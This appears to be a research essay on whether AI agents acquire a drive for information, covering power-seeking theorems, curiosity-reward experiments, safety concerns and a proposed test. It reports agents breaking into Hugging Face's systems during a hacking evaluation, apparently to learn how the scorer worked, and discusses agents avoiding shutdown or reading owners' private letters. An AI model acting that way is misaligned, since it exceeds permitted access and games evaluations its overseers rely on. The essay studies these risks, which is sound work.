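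The same calculation applies to the household robot. Suppose it puts a mug in the sink with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check catches 90% of mistakes in time to fix them. If success is worth 1, the first check gains 0.009. If it finds nothing wrong, a second gains about 0.0009. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, the robot should check once and stop, but with no penalty it should keep checking forever. It would do so because its designers left out a penalty for time, though an owner might mistake the repeated checking for a drive to inspect sinks.

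### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the convergence argument into mathematics. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where V* is the most total reward that an agent can collect from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. A state has high power if an agent there could do well whatever the reward turned out to be.

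Suppose each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot shut in one room forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a room. If it can choose one of two rooms to stay in, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two random numbers. With three rooms to choose from, its power is 3/4. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

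However, the theorems are about optimal policies in environments where the agent always sees the current state. An optimal policy already makes the best use of how the environment works, so looking for more information can't improve it. In the two-door problem, it would walk straight to the door with the prize. The theorems support the claim that agents with many different goals would avoid being shut down, but they don't directly show whether those agents would look behind doors.

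It might be possible to extend them by counting what the agent knows as part of the state. Looking would then open up more futures, because the agent could choose a door according to what it saw. But "most reward functions" would include many that reward the agent for being ignorant, so we could infer less about ordinary goals from a count of reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) acknowledge in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents needn't be close to optimal. They replace optimality with *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing the goal can change the choice. In their example, Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple. If these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six possible orders and a fruit is best in the other four, so an agent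 that picks the best outcome stays alive in most orders.

A "stubborn" rule makes the same choice whatever its setting. A learned drive for information would resemble this rule, since the robot would look at the wallpaper whatever its goal. A theorem about how choices vary with goals can show that many goals favour looking, but it can't show that an agent will look when its goal gives it no reason to.

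Researchers also disagree over what these theorems show about power-seeking, their own subject. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to using the leading theorems as evidence that artificial agents are likely to seek power.

A recent incident gives some practical support to the convergence argument. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation, said in an interview that the agents did many things because they might be generally useful, such as improving their internet access. Nobody asked the agents to seek this information,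 but knowing how a scorer works helps an agent score well, so the incident can be explained without a separate drive for information.

### Simulations in which useful rewards emerge

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked where a reward for exploring might come from. They separated an agent's reward from its *fitness*, which stands in for an animal's reproductive success. They then searched over many reward functions. For each one, an agent learned from that reward over its whole lifetime in randomly chosen environments, and they kept the one that led to the highest average fitness. The agent never learned from its fitness unless the reward happened to match it.

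In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent moves around a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. Its fitness is the amount of food it eats. Closed boxes contain food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it the moment after opening the box. They tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so it could not gain any fitness during that time.

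The best reward function rewarded eating, and it penalized a hungry agent less for opening a box (−0.01) than for its other actions (−0.05). The agent therefore spent the first half of its life, when there was no food, opening boxes, and by the time food arrived it knew how to reach and open them. When food was available throughout the agent's life, the best function gave a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box while hungry.

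Some other reward functions led the agent to keep both boxes open even more often, but it then failed to stop and eat. Selection therefore favoured a limited amount of play.

The second experiment is closer to curiosity. A bird-like agent lives in a small grid with three corridors and has to find a worm at the end of one of them. It can see the worm only when it gets there. Once it has eaten, a new worm appears in one of the other two corridors. Singh and colleagues gave the agent a reward with two parts:

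r = β_F · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. If that was 2 steps ago, the second part pays 0.5β_c, and if it was 100 steps ago, it pays 0.99β_c. The search chose the weights β_F and β_c.

| Reward | Weight on eating, β_F | Weight on actions not tried recently, β_c | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
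|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It modelled the world as if it could see everything relevant, so it kept predicting worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on trying neglected actions as on eating, which made the agent go round the corridors systematically for its whole life.

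In this experiment, an outer search produced an agent with built-in curiosity because exploring was useful in every environment it sampled. The instrumental value of information explains why the search selected that reward, but the reward itself doesn't depend on whether exploring helps at the moment. If the worm always came back to the same corridor, the agent would probably keep touring all three, because trying neglected actions would still give it more reward than eating. Singh and colleagues didn't run that test. They also chose the ingredients of the reward, including the one for neglected actions, so the search only had to find how much weight to give each.

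They argue that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. With enough time, an unchanging environment and a full view of it, a reward for eating would eventually lead to the behaviour that maximises fitness. Other rewards become worthwhile when the agent has a shorter life or a poorer view. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes a similar result from a 2019 simulation by Del Verme and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm to find which goals an agent should practise before it faces a range of tasks. The best goals to practise depended on how much time the agent would have for the tasks and on the regularities of its environment.

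Singh and colleagues also review experiments on animals. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one, so they seek information even when it delays food or means getting a shock. The chance to explore keeps motivating animals without being paired with food, whereas a signal they have learned to associate with food stops motivating them unless food keeps following it. This counts against an earlier suggestion by psychologists that animals learn to explore because exploring has led to food. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to learn that it is useful. Singh and colleagues conclude that the motive to explore evolved.

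That comparison suggests a test for machines, which is to stop paying for information and see whether the agent keeps looking for it.

### What the tests of exploring agents can reveal

Most of the experiments on exploring agents could not have detected a learned information drive. In some, the part of the system that explored isn't the part that is tested. In others, the same policy does both, but its curiosity reward stays on during the test or the test measures only success at tasks.

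| System | What it learned from | What acts in the test | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA | Explorer: disagreement. Achiever: closeness to a goal image | The achiever | Skill at reaching goals |
| Plan2Explore | Disagreement | A new policy trained on the test reward | The quality of the world model and data |
| Go-Explore, basic version | Visit counts and random actions, then the game's score | A network trained on the score | Skill at the game |
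| OMNI | Success at tasks | The same policy on tasks from its list | Skill at those tasks |
| Curious Atari agents | Prediction error | The curious policy, with its reward still on | The effects of built-in curiosity |
| Fine-tuning benchmark | An exploration reward | The exploring policy, while it trains on the new reward | Possibly a habit that outlasts its reward |

LEXA rewards its explorer for gaining information but never rewards its achiever for this, and the test uses only the achiever. The basic version of Go-Explore has no exploration policy that could have learned a habit of seeking information. OMNI's language model picks varied tasks, but its agent is rewarded only for success, so any exploration it learns has to help with some task.

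The fine-tuning benchmark comes closest to showing such a drive. Rajeswar and colleagues found that keeping the exploring policy hurt the robot arm's performance, because the arm had learned to move far from where it started and now had to stay near a target. The habit outlasted its reward and interfered with a new goal. But the arm may have learned particular movements rather than a habit of looking for new information. A policy that always swings the arm to the left isn't curious, even if swinging left was once a good way to find something new. The arm was also training on the new reward, which would tend to remove the habit.

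Researchers have tested agents with useless information, but with the curiosity reward still on. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze, and it slowed their agent's learning. In one of Viteri and colleagues' environments, several kinds of intrinsic reward favour watching random digits over inspecting a machine. These are problems with built-in curiosity, and removing the reward might fix them. In *AgentEvolver* and SIMA 2, by contrast, the judges marked down irrelevant actions, which penalised needless looking. Neither project reports whether the agents still tended to look around despite this.

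A high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions, shows that an agent is good at instrumental information-seeking, but not that it has a drive for information independent of its goal. A player has to find out by acting what the rules are and what counts as winning, so an agent must be good at gathering information to do well, which most of the tests in the table do not require. But almost every early experiment in such a game has some chance of helping, so an agent that followed the value-of-information formula would already explore a lot. A more revealing measure would be whether an agent that knows how to win a game still uses moves on objects that it has no reason to think matter.

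### Is built-in curiosity a safety problem?

A curiosity reward gives an agent a second goal, which can compete with the one its owner cares about. In the two-door example, the agent with the bonus gives up only 0.1 of reward to look at the wallpaper. But if a robot earned 0.2 for each new thing it saw, and its owner bore the losses, it might read the owner's letters or take the back off the television. This could happen even if the designers specified the main task correctly.

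Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that systems built to keep inventing new things have their own safety problem, which is whether people can control that creativity productively and predictably. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has warned that an AI with an innate curiosity drive could pursue it at the expense of what people want.

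One reply, which seems correct, is that removing the curiosity reward wouldn't remove the risk. If Bostrom is right, a capable agent without that reward will still read the letters when they help with its task, so the reward adds only the cases in which they don't help. But those extra cases matter because no one can predict them from the agent's task. Someone who knows the robot's task can guess which drawers it will open to help with that task, and can lock them.

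Another reply is that designers need the reward only during training. LEXA's separate achiever shows that this can work in a simple setting. The agents of Singh and colleagues also needed a fixed bonus because of their limitations, so an agent that can work out the value of information for itself would have less need for one.

Whether that is enough depends on the learned drive. Turner and Tadepalli note that training on a reward changes how a network behaves in new situations but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue that reward there. So a policy trained on a curiosity bonus might stop exploring as soon as its surroundings change, or it might keep exploring long after the bonus is gone. Keeping the explorer separate, as LEXA does, mostly avoids this, but that isn't possible when a single network both explores and performs the tasks.

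Leaving curiosity out also causes problems. A robot with no reason to check the door again would keep using its outdated estimate, and Singh and colleagues' bird, rewarded only for eating, nearly starved. An owner may reasonably accept some wasted checks to have a robot that notices when things have changed. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests combining intrinsic rewards whose weaknesses offset each other, and building environments with constraints such as limited energy. An agent with a limited battery would have to give up something else for each check, although the reward would still determine what it gave up.

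### An experiment that would decide the matter

The wallpaper example can be turned into an experiment in which the curiosity reward is off and the agent knows that looking won't help. Researchers would train four groups of agents from scratch, with the same networks and the same amount of practice, in many small simulated houses:

1. Agents that earn a reward only for finding a prize, in houses where they have to look for it.
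2. Agents with the same reward plus a bonus for new information.
3. Agents that set their own goals and get no outside reward.
4. Agents that earn a reward only for reaching a prize that is always in plain view, so looking never helps.

They would then freeze every network, remove all the rewards and put the agents in new houses with new goals. Each agent would face three kinds of trial, in which a look costs a few steps:

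- **Useful.** The look shows where the prize is.
- **Useless but new.** The prize is in plain view, and the look reveals something the agent has never seen.
- **Useless and familiar.** The prize is in plain view, and the look reveals something the agent has just seen.

An agent that seeks information only for its goal would look in the useful trials and go straight to the prize in the others. An agent with an information drive would also go out of its way to look at useless information, and would do so more often when the information was new than when it was familiar. The familiar trials are necessary because an agent might go to a cupboard out of clumsiness or habit. If an agent looked 10% of the time when the information was new and 5% when it was familiar, 1,000 trials of each kind would be enough to detect the difference, which would be more than four standard errors. The researchers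 would also need perhaps ten separately trained agents in each group, since agents with the same training can behave differently.

Comparing the groups would show where a drive came from. If only the agents with the bonus kept looking for information, the bonus would be the cause, and designers could avoid the drive by leaving it out. If the agents trained only to find hidden prizes also kept looking, ordinary tasks would be enough to produce a drive, and leaving out the bonus wouldn't prevent it. For autotelic learning in particular, the relevant group is the agents that set their own goals. If they gave something up to get new information in houses like those they had practised in, but not in unfamiliar ones, they would have a skill tied to the kind of house they knew.

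The researchers should vary how many steps a look takes, because a drive that disappears when a look takes two steps is much less of a concern than one that persists at twenty. They could also unfreeze the networks, train them on the new goals alone and measure how long the useless looks continue, as psychologists did with animals.

Language models are harder to test this way because they have to be trained on human writing, which is full of people investigating things. But the same trials could still be run on them. A researcher could give a model a task along with the complete answer, leave an unopened file in the same folder, impose a small penalty for opening it, and compare how often the model opens that file with how often it reopens one it has already read.
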